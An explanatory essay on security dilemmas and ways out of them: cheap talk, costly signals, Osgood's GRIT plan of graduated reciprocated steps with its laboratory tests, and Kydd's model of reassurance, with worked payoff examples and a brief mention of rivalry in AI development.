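# Costly signals, graduated reciprocation and reassurance as exits from security dilemmas

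## Mistrust between rivals and what makes a signal believable

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to make itself safer make the other less safe, so both arm even though neither wants to attack. The idea comes from international relations, where the standard examples are navies, armies and nuclear arsenals. It applies to any rivals who can hurt one another and cannot read one another's intentions, and people now use it to describe the companies and governments competing to develop artificial intelligence. Most proposals for getting out rely on reassurance, which means acting to convince a rival that you will not exploit its restraint. The psychologist Charles Osgood wanted one side to begin with small, announced steps and take larger ones if the other side responded in kind. The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how trust can grow from signals that a hostile side would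 lose too much by imitating. Both were addressing the problem that a hostile side has every reason to claim good intentions.

### Why two peaceful sides may both arm

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained the problem with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. If arming is like chasing the rabbit, each side ranks the outcomes from best to worst as follows: nobody arms, it alone is armed, both are armed, and it alone is disarmed.

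The game theorist Robert Aumann assigned payoffs to a hunt of this kind, and *Cheap Talk*, by the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996), reproduces them. In the table below, the moves are renamed and Side A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A arms** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose A thinks that B will restrain itself with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 9*p* to A, and arming is worth 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*, so restraint is better only if *p* is above 7/8. Even a side that prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome will therefore arm if it sees more than one chance in eight that the other is arming. The same calculation applies to B. If both have that much doubt, both arm without having miscalculated, and each ends up with 7 when it could have had 9.

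Some of the doubt concerns what the other side wants. In the models, a trustworthy type prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other side, as both sides do in the table, while an untrustworthy type prefers to exploit. If A's 8 were a 10, A would be untrustworthy and would do better by arming whatever B did. If both sides had such preferences, they would be in the prisoner's dilemma, the better-known game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does.

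But B can fear that A will arm even if B thinks A is trustworthy, so long as B thinks A is nervous about B. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two sides that each almost certainly prefer that neither acquire new weapons, but each side has a small chance of being a type that always wants them. Under some conditions, that small chance makes an arms race certain. The most nervous peaceful types arm as a precaution against the rare hostile type. This raises the chance of facing an armed rival, so slightly less nervous types arm too, and so on until all of them arm.

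Jervis found much the same reasoning in a British army memorandum of 1903. Britain was considering a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, and feared that Russia was too. According to the memorandum, if both built, Britain would have wasted a good deal of money but otherwise be no worse off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. On balance, it was therefore better to build. Jervis points out that the possibility that neither side would build appears nowhere in the memorandum.

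Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else, and the table supports this. If the payoff for being the only one to show restraint rises from 0 to 6 and the other payoffs stay the same, the confidence A needs drops from 7/8 to 1/2. A side that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. This is partly why Osgood preferred small steps.

### Why a promise is not enough

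Rivals can try to reduce mistrust by saying that they mean no harm. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because a false one is as easy to make as a true one. Cheap talk can still be useful, and Farrell and Rabin give two tests of whether to believe it. A message is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to do what it said. It is self-signaling if only a speaker telling the truth would want it believed.

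In the table above, the promise "we will restrain ourselves" is self-committing, since if B believes it and holds back, A gets 9 by keeping its word and 8 by breaking it. It is not self-signaling, because an A that has already decided to arm will make the same promise, getting 8 if B believes it and 7 if B does not. Aumann concluded that B learns nothing from the promise. If A is untrustworthy, the promise is not even self-committing.

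Farrell and Rabin recognized the strength of this argument but suspected that talk would still help, and laboratory results largely supported them. In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) had 162 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them undergraduates, play games for small sums. In stag hunts without messages, players chose the cooperative move 35% of the time. When one player first sent a written message stating an intention to cooperate, both sender and receiver cooperated 94% of the time. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message, players promised to cooperate in 80% of cases, but about 90% of the moves were defections.

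In another variant, everyone knew that senders had to commit to their own move before writing the message. Cooperation after a cooperative message then fell to 52%, which Charness could not distinguish statistically from the results without messages. A government that talks of restraint with its arms programme already under way looks more like this sender than like the one who kept their word 94% of the time. Messages also worked less well in an earlier stag hunt experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, which Charness reports. Both players sent messages at once, and 81% of the messages announced the cooperative move, but only 42% of the moves were cooperative.

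Unlike rivals in a security dilemma, Charness's players also knew which game they were in. McDaniel (2011), in *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, came closer to the rivals' situation. One player knew whether the payoffs formed a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and the other had only a 70% indication. Talk benefited the informed player only when the payoffs carried little risk. The theory in *Arms Races and Negotiations* has a similar limit. If the hostile type is rare enough, talk can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero, even where the race would be certain without talk. Promises are therefore worth making between sides that are already fairly sure of each other, but they do much less where suspicion is heavy and a mistake would be ruinous.

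### Actions that a hostile side would not copy

A costly signal is an action that a side with hostile aims would find too costly or risky to imitate. As Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, the signal's credibility comes from the cost a dishonest sender would bear. The honest sender may bear a large cost or none. An observer learns nothing from a costly gesture that both types would make equally readily, but can learn a lot from a free one if only an impostor would suffer by it. Theorists call a signal separating when trustworthy types send it and untrustworthy types do not, and Kydd's model sets out the conditions for such a signal.

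*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a signal costly. Leaders can tie their hands, making it costly to break a promise or back down from a threat later, typically by committing themselves so publicly that people at home will punish a retreat. They can also sink costs, incurring them immediately and irrecoverably whatever happens later, as in Fearon's example of mobilising troops.

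In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) observed that sunk-cost and tied-hands signals differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these two properties gives four types of signal, of which the literature had named only two. Quek called the other two installment costs and reducible costs.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the bill depend on later conduct? | Example |
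|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | A public pledge that voters would punish a leader for abandoning |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Guarding and staffing the base year after year |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, the sender recovers some of it by keeping its word | Packing one's bags after a quarrel and threatening to move out |

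The base belongs in the table twice because most real signals mix several kinds of cost. Its construction is a sunk cost. Its upkeep, which Quek roughly estimates at 260 million dollars a year for one NATO base, is an installment cost. The sender may stop paying installments, a weakness that sunk costs do not have, and an observer has to guess whether it will. Unless stopping would cost more than continuing, something else has to hold the sender to the payments, and Quek suggests tied hands.

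Reducible costs work by making it easier to do what one has said one will do. Someone with packed bags, for example, can leave more easily. A government that builds shelters or moves civilians away from a border barely improves its chances on the battlefield, but it would suffer less in a war, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantánamo. Soviet intelligence also picked up an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev received that report just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement.

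Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat had cost the threatening country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then judged how likely that country was to follow through. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, only the high cost made the threat more credible. Reducible costs did so even when low. The participants were members of the public judging invented countries, so the result is only a hint about how people read signals. In an earlier game experiment by Quek, receivers backed down equally often whether or not the sender had incurred sunk costs, which gives some further reason for caution.

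### Signals and commitments

People confuse signals, which reveal what a side wants, with commitments, which change what it can gain, because the same act often does both. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, separates them with a small model in which a state decides whether to join an institution, such as a trade body, and a partner then decides whether to cooperate with it.

These numbers illustrate the model but are not Martin's own. Cheating a cooperative partner is worth 10 to any state, while keeping the bargain is worth 7 to a reliable state and 3 to an unreliable one. With no bargain, every state gets 0. Without a penalty, both types cheat, because 10 is more than either gets from keeping the bargain. If the institution fines a state 8 for cheating, cheating is worth only 2, so both types keep the bargain. In this case of pure commitment, the partner does not need to know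 which type it is dealing with.

Martin thinks most institutions are weaker than this, and cites a finding that allies break their commitments in about a quarter of wars. With a fine of 5, cheating is worth 5. The reliable state keeps the bargain and the unreliable one cheats, but both still want to join, so the partner can't use membership to tell them apart.

An entry fee can make membership a signal of reliability. At a fee of 6, a reliable state gains 1 by joining and an unreliable state would lose 1, so only the reliable state joins and its partner can cooperate safely. At a fee of 2, the unreliable state also joins, pretending to be reliable. At a fee of 8, neither joins, and reliable states miss the cooperation they could have had. The fee in this example must therefore fall between 5 and 7, but whoever sets it does not know the payoffs exactly.

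Some agreements seem to work almost wholly as signals. Martin cites Jana von Stein's study of an International Monetary Fund article that bars certain currency practices. Von Stein found that signing set apart the states that could easily comply but did little to constrain them afterwards.

For rivals in an arms race, signals and commitments differ largely in how long their effect lasts. A signal may truthfully show what today's leaders want. But Jervis observed that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to the same path, so a rival also has to worry about intentions that do not exist yet. A commitment can outlast a change of mind if somebody would notice a breach and penalize it. That requires verification, or some way for one side to check that the other is doing what it says.

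### From threats to restraint

Nearly all of this theory developed around threats. Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that in the 1950s the United States needed to persuade others that it would go to war for its distant interests, and that the economist Thomas Schelling proposed tying hands as the answer. Quek's experiments also concern a country threatening war. In both cases the sender has to show that it will act, whereas reassurance requires it to show that it will not act, even when it could gain by doing so.

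Yoder argues that reassuring a rival is harder than making a believable threat. Leaders can tie their hands by exposing themselves to a penalty if they go back on their word. A leader who means to fight can do this safely when making a threat, because the penalty applies only to backing down. Tying hands is harder with a promise of restraint. Voters who dislike concessions are unlikely to punish a leader for going back on one, and in the experiments that Yoder cites, the penalty for breaking an assurance was either weaker than the penalty for abandoning a threat or absent.

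Rising power also makes reassurance less believable. A state that is growing stronger has good reason to cooperate for now, whatever it plans to do later, because early hostility would provoke opposition while it is still weak. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. American observers could learn little from its cooperation, since a hostile China would have behaved the same way. Rising power does not undermine threats in this way, because a state willing to fight today will be more willing when it is stronger.

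An observer may also be unsure why a state is acting. China might be seeking control in the South China Sea for reasons of national identity, which matter little to the United States, or to command trade routes, which matters a great deal. A state with hostile aims will offer the harmless explanation. In open bargaining, however, it wants its opponent to know which issues it cares about most.

Reassuring a rival can also leave an honest state worse off. A state that buys weapons to back up a threat keeps the weapons, which offset part of their cost. A state that gives up weapons to reassure a rival becomes more vulnerable to that rival and to everyone else. Yoder infers this problem from the signals that scholars have proposed, and concedes that how often states face it is an empirical question. When they do, a trustworthy state may offer only small gestures, which an untrustworthy state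 can copy without giving up too much.

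## Osgood's plan for graduated, reciprocated steps and its laboratory tests

Osgood thought one side could gradually reduce a rival's mistrust by repeatedly making small gestures and openly stating their purpose. He set out the plan in his 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, and called it GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, Osgood (1983) recalled noticing the acronym while doodling at a conference. He generally disliked acronyms but kept this one because the plan would take determination and patience.

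Osgood got the idea from the way arms races work. One side takes a step without asking the other, the step provokes a more aggressive one in return, and technology and logistics limit the size of each step. Osgood proposed to keep this pattern but reverse its direction. One side would take small steps to lower tension, well within its own safety limits, and count on the rival's habit of responding. If the rival responded, the next step could be larger. The 1962 book, which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes, describes the result as "an arms race in reverse".

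Osgood had a little evidence that rivals copy friendly moves as well as hostile ones. Early in 1961 the Soviet Union returned the crew of an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, and President Kennedy then repeated that American U-2 spy flights had ended. According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a Harvard student newspaper's account of Osgood's talk that October, he saw a marked change afterwards in how each country's editorials portrayed the other. This was only one exchange, and a change in editorials doesn't show that either country would reduce its weapons. The best-known trial of something like GRIT came in the thaw of 1963.

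Osgood's plan differs from unilateral disarmament, though people easily confuse the two. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz explained the difference in the 1960s in *Unilateral Initiatives*. A country that takes unilateral initiatives makes limited cuts and invites its rival to do likewise, whereas one that disarms unilaterally quickly dismantles its forces, or at least its nuclear arsenal, whatever its rival does.

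### The rules and the reasons for them

Osgood's 1983 article lists ten rules. Sarah Bidgood, a researcher on nuclear arms control, notes that his later versions of the plan put much more weight than the original on protecting the initiator if the other side defects.

Under GRIT, no step may reduce a country's ability to inflict unacceptable nuclear damage on an attacker or to meet a conventional attack with a conventional response of suitable size. Osgood regarded the nuclear arsenal as a secure base from which a country could take small risks, provided that it kept only the minimum needed for deterrence and made clear that it would use the weapons only in retaliation. He wanted conventional forces to stay roughly equal wherever the two sides face each other, though their level could fall. Withdrawals should begin in the calmest regions and reach the most tense ones last.

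The size of each step depends on how the other side has responded so far. The initiator can risk more after a genuine response of suitable size, but if there is no response, it takes another step about as risky as the last. Osgood conceded that GRIT involves risk, as does everything else in the nuclear age, including doing nothing, but he said GRIT's risk "comes in small packages".

Aumann's stag hunt payoffs give a rough idea of the value of Osgood's small steps. Mutual restraint gives each side 9, mutual arming gives each 7, and a side that restrains itself alone gets 0. If both are arming and one side stops completely, it gains 2 if the other follows and loses 7 if the other does not. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the other side will reciprocate is above 7/9, or about 78%. If the first side goes only a twentieth of the way, and reciprocation would lead by stages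 to full mutual restraint, it risks 0.35 for the same gain of 2, so the chance need only be about 15%. But if the exchange ended after that first step, the gain would be 0.1, and the initiator would again need a 78% chance.

Small steps are therefore worth the risk only if they lead to larger ones. The international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, objects that nothing in GRIT ensures that they will. A rival that has cooperated on small matters may cheat on larger ones, because the temptation grows with each round. Kydd's model starts from a related objection, that a hostile side can easily fake small steps.

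Osgood also wanted the steps to vary in kind and place. A country that keeps making concessions in one area, such as submarines, becomes weak there. Repeated moves in the same area can also seem threatening to the rival and leave it fewer ways to respond. The list in the 1962 book includes cultural, scientific, economic, political and legal initiatives as well as disarmament.

Several other rules follow from Osgood's view that people in a conflict see everything "we" do as good and everything "they" do as bad. The same act, such as sending troops to a friendly country on the enemy's border, then looks acceptable to one side and outrageous to the other. Osgood recalled that in the 1960s many Americans found it hard to believe that the Soviet Union and China had become enemies, and suspected a Communist trick. Someone who thinks this way will also suspect a trick if the other side withdraws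 without explanation.

Under Osgood's plan, the initiator should announce at the outset that its whole policy has changed and present every step as part of the new policy. Osgood rejected the military idea of an optimum mix of threats and conciliation because he thought each would destroy the other's credibility. For the same reason, he wanted leaders to control a campaign of de-escalation as tightly as a war. An unapproved, provocative patrol could undo months of work.

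The initiator also announces each step some time before taking it. Even a friendly move may alarm the rival if it is sudden, and the announcement helps the rival interpret it correctly. Osgood warned against opening with a large, abrupt concession, which a rival might see as a loss of nerve and a chance to press harder. The 1962 book, unlike the 1983 list, adds that the rival should be unable to predict the place, time or type of a step before the announcement.

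Each announcement invites the rival to respond, which puts it under some pressure from world opinion. The initiator does not specify the response, because a precise request would sound like a demand, and a demand implies punishment for refusing. Osgood also believed that nothing softens an opponent as much as freely choosing to make a conciliatory move of its own. He therefore accepted any response meant to reduce tension.

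The initiator then carries out the step on the announced date, whether or not the rival has promised anything in return. Osgood considered this the best evidence of sincerity. The initiator should weigh the danger before the announcement, since withdrawing afterwards would lose what the announcement was supposed to gain. The initiator should also keep taking steps for a considerable period even if the rival doesn't respond, because pressure on the rival builds with each announced act. Osgood admitted that this rule "raises the hackles of most military men".

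Finally, the steps should be as unambiguous and as easy to check as possible. Suspicious governments are secretive and resist inspection, so Osgood wanted early steps whose meaning would be obvious without it. He expected governments to resist verification less as their suspicion eased.

### An example with five steps

In his 1961 talk, Osgood suggested that America give up some foreign bases and show that it did not intend to strike first by making its early-warning system work in both directions. If two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, shared a long border and were in an arms race, one of them might follow these suggestions by planning the steps below and announcing each a month ahead.

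| Step | What A does | How B can check | What A risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancels an exercise on the calmest stretch of the border | Observers on the spot | Some lost training |
| 2 | Shares its early-warning data with B | Comparison with B's own radar | B learns how much A can see |
| 3 | Closes one overseas base | Satellites and journalists | Slower help for one ally |
| 4 | Stops producing one type of bomber | Inspectors at the factory | A gap in its forces if B keeps building |
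| 5 | Withdraws some tanks from the tensest stretch of the border | Satellites and inspectors | Less time to meet a ground attack |

A opens with a speech explaining the policy, announces step 1 and invites B to respond as it sees fit. If B responds by freeing some fishermen it had arrested, it has given up nothing military, but Osgood would have counted this as an answer. A then goes on to step 2 and, if B answers that too, to steps 3 and 4. A takes step 5 only when B has done enough for A to withdraw the tanks without losing rough equality on the border.

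If B instead does nothing after step 2, A puts off step 3 and takes a step about as risky as step 2 in another field, such as lifting some trade restrictions. If B still does not respond, A tries another field. Small unanswered steps can add up to a large concession. Osgood did not specify how long a "considerable period" is, so the limit on A's concessions is its refusal to give up its power to retaliate or its rough equality in conventional forces.

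B might also exploit a step, for example by moving troops to the stretch of border where A had cancelled its exercise. A can respond by sending a similar number of troops to the same place and explaining why. It adds no further punishment and still carries out any step it has already announced elsewhere. This response is delicate because Osgood thought threats and promises undermine each other, so A has to resist the particular act without appearing to have dropped the policy.

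### How GRIT differs from tit-for-tat and from negotiation

A player using tit-for-tat in a repeated game cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. This suits players who start on good terms, but if two rivals who are already arming both adopt it, each will keep arming because the other did last time. Bartos and Wehr, who write on conflict theory, give the example of the Sicilian vendetta, which cannot end until somebody takes a first step towards reconciliation. They recommend matching the other side's moves but occasionally de-escalating first.

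A single friendly step may not be enough. In the table below, B always plays tit-for-tat. In the first case, A restrains itself once and then goes back to copying B. In the second, A restrains itself twice before copying B again.

| Round | A takes one step | B | A takes two steps | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arms | Arms | Arms | Arms |
| 1 | Restrains | Arms | Restrains | Arms |
| 2 | Arms | Restrains | Restrains | Restrains |
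| 3 | Restrains | Arms | Restrains | Restrains |

If A takes only one step, A and B take turns exploiting each other for as long as the game lasts. A second step lets them settle into mutual restraint after one round in which A alone holds back. A has to take that step just after B has armed, when tit-for-tat would have A arm as well. Osgood's rule about continuing without an answer covers this case. If B arms whatever A does, the second step only adds to A's losses.

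A government following GRIT also explains its pattern of moves in advance, while a tit-for-tat player leaves its opponent to work out the pattern from the moves. Because GRIT allows for answers of a different kind or size, the initiator has to judge what counts as an answer, whereas a tit-for-tat player just copies the last move.

In a negotiation, neither side has to act until both agree on terms, and each has a reason to wait for the other to concede first. Osgood told his Harvard audience that disarmament talks seemed futile in the atmosphere of the time. Under GRIT, each government chooses its own steps and timing, so the two sides don't have to agree on how many bombers equal one overseas base. Osgood wrote in 1962 that the process was "more like courtship than marriage". He thought it might give negotiations the momentum they lacked.

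However, governments have reasons to prefer negotiation. A treaty specifies what each side must do, which makes a breach easier to identify, and it sets where the process stops. Clinton St. Quarterly suggests that the superpowers favoured negotiated arms control largely because they could control its results, whereas a rival drawn into GRIT may make its own offers, which the initiator then has to answer.

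### The experiments

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and several co-workers tested GRIT in the laboratory with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds against an opponent who was supposedly one person but in fact followed one of four programmes:

- GRIT, with a general statement of intent, announcements of particular moves, and some retaliation when the players exploited it
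- a competitive strategy that used announcements to deceive
- tit-for-tat without any messages
- cooperation half of the time, as a control

Both groups and individuals cooperated more with GRIT than with any of the other three programmes. In the last ten rounds, all four programmes switched to constant cooperation without announcements. Because players then faced identical opponents, GRIT's advantage disappeared by the end of the game, though it lasted for some rounds after the switch. This doesn't show that GRIT wears off with use, since no opponent was using it by then. Nor does it show whether GRIT leaves lasting trust, since even the opponent that had been lying was now giving players a reason to cooperate.

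In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) later tested whether unbroken cooperation would work as well as GRIT. They first classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors. For ten rounds the opponent cooperated half of the time. For the next ten it used GRIT, tit-for-tat or unbroken cooperation, and for the last ten it always cooperated. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT. The failure of unbroken cooperation in the middle rounds supports Osgood's view that people need help to interpret a friendly act.

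The competitors' response is also encouraging because a rival in need of reassurance probably has much the same view of people as they do. After the game, the competitors rated people in general as more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did.

GRIT in these experiments combined statements, announcements and retaliation, so the comparisons don't show which part produced its effects. Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, separated the moves from the messages. Forty men and forty women played a game presented as an arms race, with six possible moves per round instead of the basic game's two. Their simulated opponent used either GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without communication. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and GRIT with communication drew the most. But players also took advantage of the GRIT opponent more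 often. Communication reduced their use of deception against it, and Betz thought the strategy might need changes to prevent exploitation. One such change, mixing in tit-for-tat, did no better than standard GRIT in a later six-move game with 120 players.

An earlier experiment gives some guidance on the separate problem of how hard to retaliate. Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, had 60 women threaten an opponent with a ten-point penalty for failing to cooperate. When a player imposed the penalty, the opponent could take 0, 5, 10 or 20 points in return. The opponent then began sending honest promises of cooperation. In the first rounds after this, players who had lost ten points, the same as they had inflicted, cooperated more than those who had lost five or twenty. In the example, A comes closest to this equal retaliation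 by sending about as many troops as its rival has sent.

These results look better than those from Charness's prisoner's dilemma, where most players broke their promises, but the experiments measured different things. Charness studied whether people keep promises when they gain by breaking them. Lindskold's GRIT opponent was programmed to keep its promises, and the experiment measured how people responded. A government trying GRIT would face both problems, since its rival has to believe that it will keep its word even though no programme forces it to.

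### What the games leave out

Studies of relations between nations offer some support for the laboratory results. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed such studies along with experiments and computer simulations. Both the experiments and the studies of nations indicated that a side can generally win an adversary's cooperation by reciprocating as a rule and making unilateral gestures to break out of mutual competition. This supports the central idea of GRIT but doesn't show that a government needs all ten rules, because tit-for-tat with an occasional friendly step would also fit the finding.

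Cooperation in these games also depends on how the experimenter runs them. Messé (1971) found that people cooperated more when they understood the game well and when they had come for money rather than course credit, although the amount of money made no significant difference. Messé concluded that earlier studies showing little cooperation over fewer than fifty rounds were not valid models of real conflict. The games in the 1978 and 1983 experiments lasted thirty rounds. Their comparisons between strategies may still be valid, since players in every condition had the same instructions and incentives. However, the amount of cooperation in a laboratory does not indicate how often a government would respond.

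In one respect the Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder test than the situation Osgood cared about, because its players gain by exploiting a cooperative partner, while two trustworthy governments in a security dilemma would both prefer mutual restraint. But a player who trusts the wrong opponent loses a few points and can be more careful in the next round, while a government may not get another chance. The games also normally keep the same payoffs throughout, so they provide little evidence about Wheeler's worry that a well-behaved rival will cheat once the stakes have grown.

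Governments are also less free to respond than players in a laboratory. The 1978 experiment showed that GRIT works on groups as well as individuals, but those groups had no voters, allies or arms industry. Horowitz pointed out that workers in military production might fear for their jobs, and that competition with the Soviet Union had become part of how American politics worked. He also doubted that officials under stress would respond rationally to a rational policy. Osgood thought that anxiety drives people back to their most habitual reactions, so a new approach is hardest to see when they most need one. He proposed reducing the anxiety first, through steps small enough for even a frightened government to take.

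## Kydd's model of reassurance by costly signals

If a conciliatory step is small enough for a frightened government to take, a hostile government may be able to take it too. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out how much a side must risk before a rival can learn anything from its restraint. The central result is that two trustworthy sides can reassure each other if trustworthy sides will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Kydd illustrated this with the concessions of the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and developed the theory in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

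### Types and trust

Each side in the model knows its own type but not its rival's. Kydd defines trust as the probability that one side assigns to the other being trustworthy (Yoder and Haynes 2020, *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*). Trust of 0.3 means that a side sees a 30% chance that its rival would rather return its restraint than exploit it. This is a belief about what the rival wants, not what it will do, since a trustworthy rival may still arm out of fear.

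The payoffs below are a simplified example and not Kydd's own numbers.

| Outcome | Payoff to a trustworthy side | Payoff to an untrustworthy side |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 2 | 2 |
| It arms and the rival does not | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Both arm | 0 | 0 |
| The rival arms and it does not | −2 | −2 |

The types differ only in what they gain by exploiting a rival.

Suppose the two sides meet only once, and both have the same level of trust, *t*. A trustworthy side that restrains itself gets 2 if its rival is trustworthy and also restrains itself, and −2 if its rival is untrustworthy, so on average it gets 2*t* − 2(1 − *t*). If it arms, it gets 0.5 from a trustworthy rival and nothing from an untrustworthy one, or 0.5*t* on average. Restraint is better only if *t* is at least 2/3.5, or about 0.57.

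With trust of 0.3, restraint is worth −0.8 and arming is worth 0.15. Two trustworthy sides with that little trust will both arm and get nothing, although each could have had 2 if both had shown restraint.

Arming also tends to lower trust further. Kydd argued in the 2005 book that trustworthy states sometimes come into conflict, but that a conflict should still make observers more confident that the states involved are untrustworthy. Suppose half of all rivals are trustworthy, 60% of these arm out of fear, and every untrustworthy rival arms. A side that sees its rival arm should then lower its estimate of the probability that the rival is trustworthy from 50% to 37.5%. After a long arms race, two trustworthy sides may have good reason to distrust each other.

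Kydd thought most Cold War mistrust was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. He rejected the common view that both sides were ready to compromise and failed only because they misjudged each other. Reassurance can help two trustworthy sides recognize each other, but it can't make an untrustworthy side trustworthy.

### Risking part of the stakes first

Kydd's solution is to divide the encounter into two rounds. In the first, both sides choose simultaneously whether to restrain themselves, with only part of the stakes at risk. Each then sees what the other did, revises its trust and chooses again with the rest at stake. For instance, two countries that might each scrap 100 missiles could first decide whether to scrap 35, and later decide whether to scrap the other 65.

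Let *a* be the share of the stakes in the first round. That round separates the types if trustworthy sides restrain themselves and untrustworthy ones arm. Afterwards, a trustworthy side continues to restrain itself only if its rival restrained itself in the first round. This pattern holds only if neither type would gain by departing from it.

A trustworthy side that restrains itself in the first round gets the full 2, over both rounds, from a trustworthy rival. An untrustworthy rival costs it 2*a*, after which it stops. On average it gets 2*t* − 2*a*(1 − *t*). If it arms in the first round instead, it gets 0.5*a* from a trustworthy rival, which then refuses to cooperate further, so its average is 0.5*at*. It will therefore take the first step if

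*a* ≤ 2*t* / (0.5*t* + 2(1 − *t*)).

An untrustworthy side that arms at once gets 2.5*a* from a trustworthy rival and nothing later, or 2.5*at* on average. If it imitates a trustworthy side, it gets 2*a* from a trustworthy rival in the first round and then 2.5(1 − *a*) by exploiting that rival in the second. But it also loses 2*a* if its rival turns out to be untrustworthy and arms at once. It will not imitate if

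*a* ≥ 2.5*t* / (3*t* + 2(1 − *t*)).

With trust of 0.3, a trustworthy side will risk up to 0.39 of the stakes, and an untrustworthy side will imitate any step smaller than 0.33. A first step between 0.33 and 0.39 therefore distinguishes the two types. The table gives the average payoffs for a step below, within and above this range, assuming that the rival treats first-round restraint as proof of trustworthiness.

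| Share at stake in the first round | Trustworthy side restrains | Trustworthy side arms | Untrustworthy side imitates | Untrustworthy side arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.09 | −0.18 | 0.45 |

When the first round carries 0.10 of the stakes, both types prefer restraint in that round. An untrustworthy side gives up very little by holding back, and it hopes to exploit its rival over the remaining 0.90. But if every untrustworthy side does this, restraint in the first round doesn't show which type a side is, so trust stays at 0.3 and trustworthy sides arm in the second round.

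Restraint can raise trust from 0.3 to the 0.57 needed to continue only if no more than about a third of untrustworthy sides imitate it. In Yoder and Haynes's account of the model, untrustworthy sides sometimes imitate it when trust and first-round stakes are both low. Trustworthy sides then cooperate only some of the time in the second round, which carries most of the stakes, and untrustworthy sides cheat some of those that cooperate.

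At 0.60, a rival that took the step would be very believable, because no untrustworthy side would imitate it. But no trustworthy side would take the step either.

With a first step of 0.35, two trustworthy sides each get 0.7 in the first round and 1.3 in the second. A trustworthy side that meets an untrustworthy one loses 0.7 in the first round and then stops cooperating. If its trust is 0.3, it expects this loss seven times in ten, and the step is still barely worth taking.

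Risk, rather than expense, makes the step believable. Two trustworthy sides end up losing nothing by taking it, since they still receive the full payoff of 2. An impostor has to give up a chance to exploit its rival now and risk meeting another hostile side, in return for a second round with only 65% of the stakes. This reasoning requires each side to see what the other did in the first round. A rival that can secretly keep the missiles it claims to have scrapped can imitate restraint without running the risk.

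### How much mistrust the signal can overcome

Less trust calls for a smaller first step. The table applies the two conditions to several levels of trust.

| Trust | Most that a trustworthy side will risk | Least that an untrustworthy side will not imitate | Steps that separate the types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.39 |
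| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | None |

Costly signals can no longer reassure once trust falls to about 0.17. At 0.1, for example, an untrustworthy side would copy any step that a trustworthy side would dare to take.

This seems to contradict Kydd, who wrote in the 2005 book that trustworthy states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". In Yoder and Haynes's account of his reasoning, trustworthy and untrustworthy states lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only untrustworthy states want to exploit others, so restraint makes them give up an opportunity that trustworthy states do not value. A trustworthy state should then always be willing to risk a little more than an untrustworthy one.

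Whether a window exists depends on what each type expects to win in the second round. In the example, a trustworthy side expects mutual restraint, worth 2, while an untrustworthy side expects to exploit its rival, worth 2.5. When trust is very low, this larger prize makes the untrustworthy side more willing to run risks, which Kydd's central result rules out. Yoder and Haynes use payoffs that make both prizes worth 2. With their numbers, a window exists at every level of trust, and at a trust level of 0.1 it runs from about 0.17 to 0.20 of the stakes.

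Kydd's optimism is justified if a hostile side can gain no more from betrayal than a peaceful side gains from lasting cooperation. That may be true of many disputes over trade or borders, but it is less likely where one successful betrayal could decide the contest.

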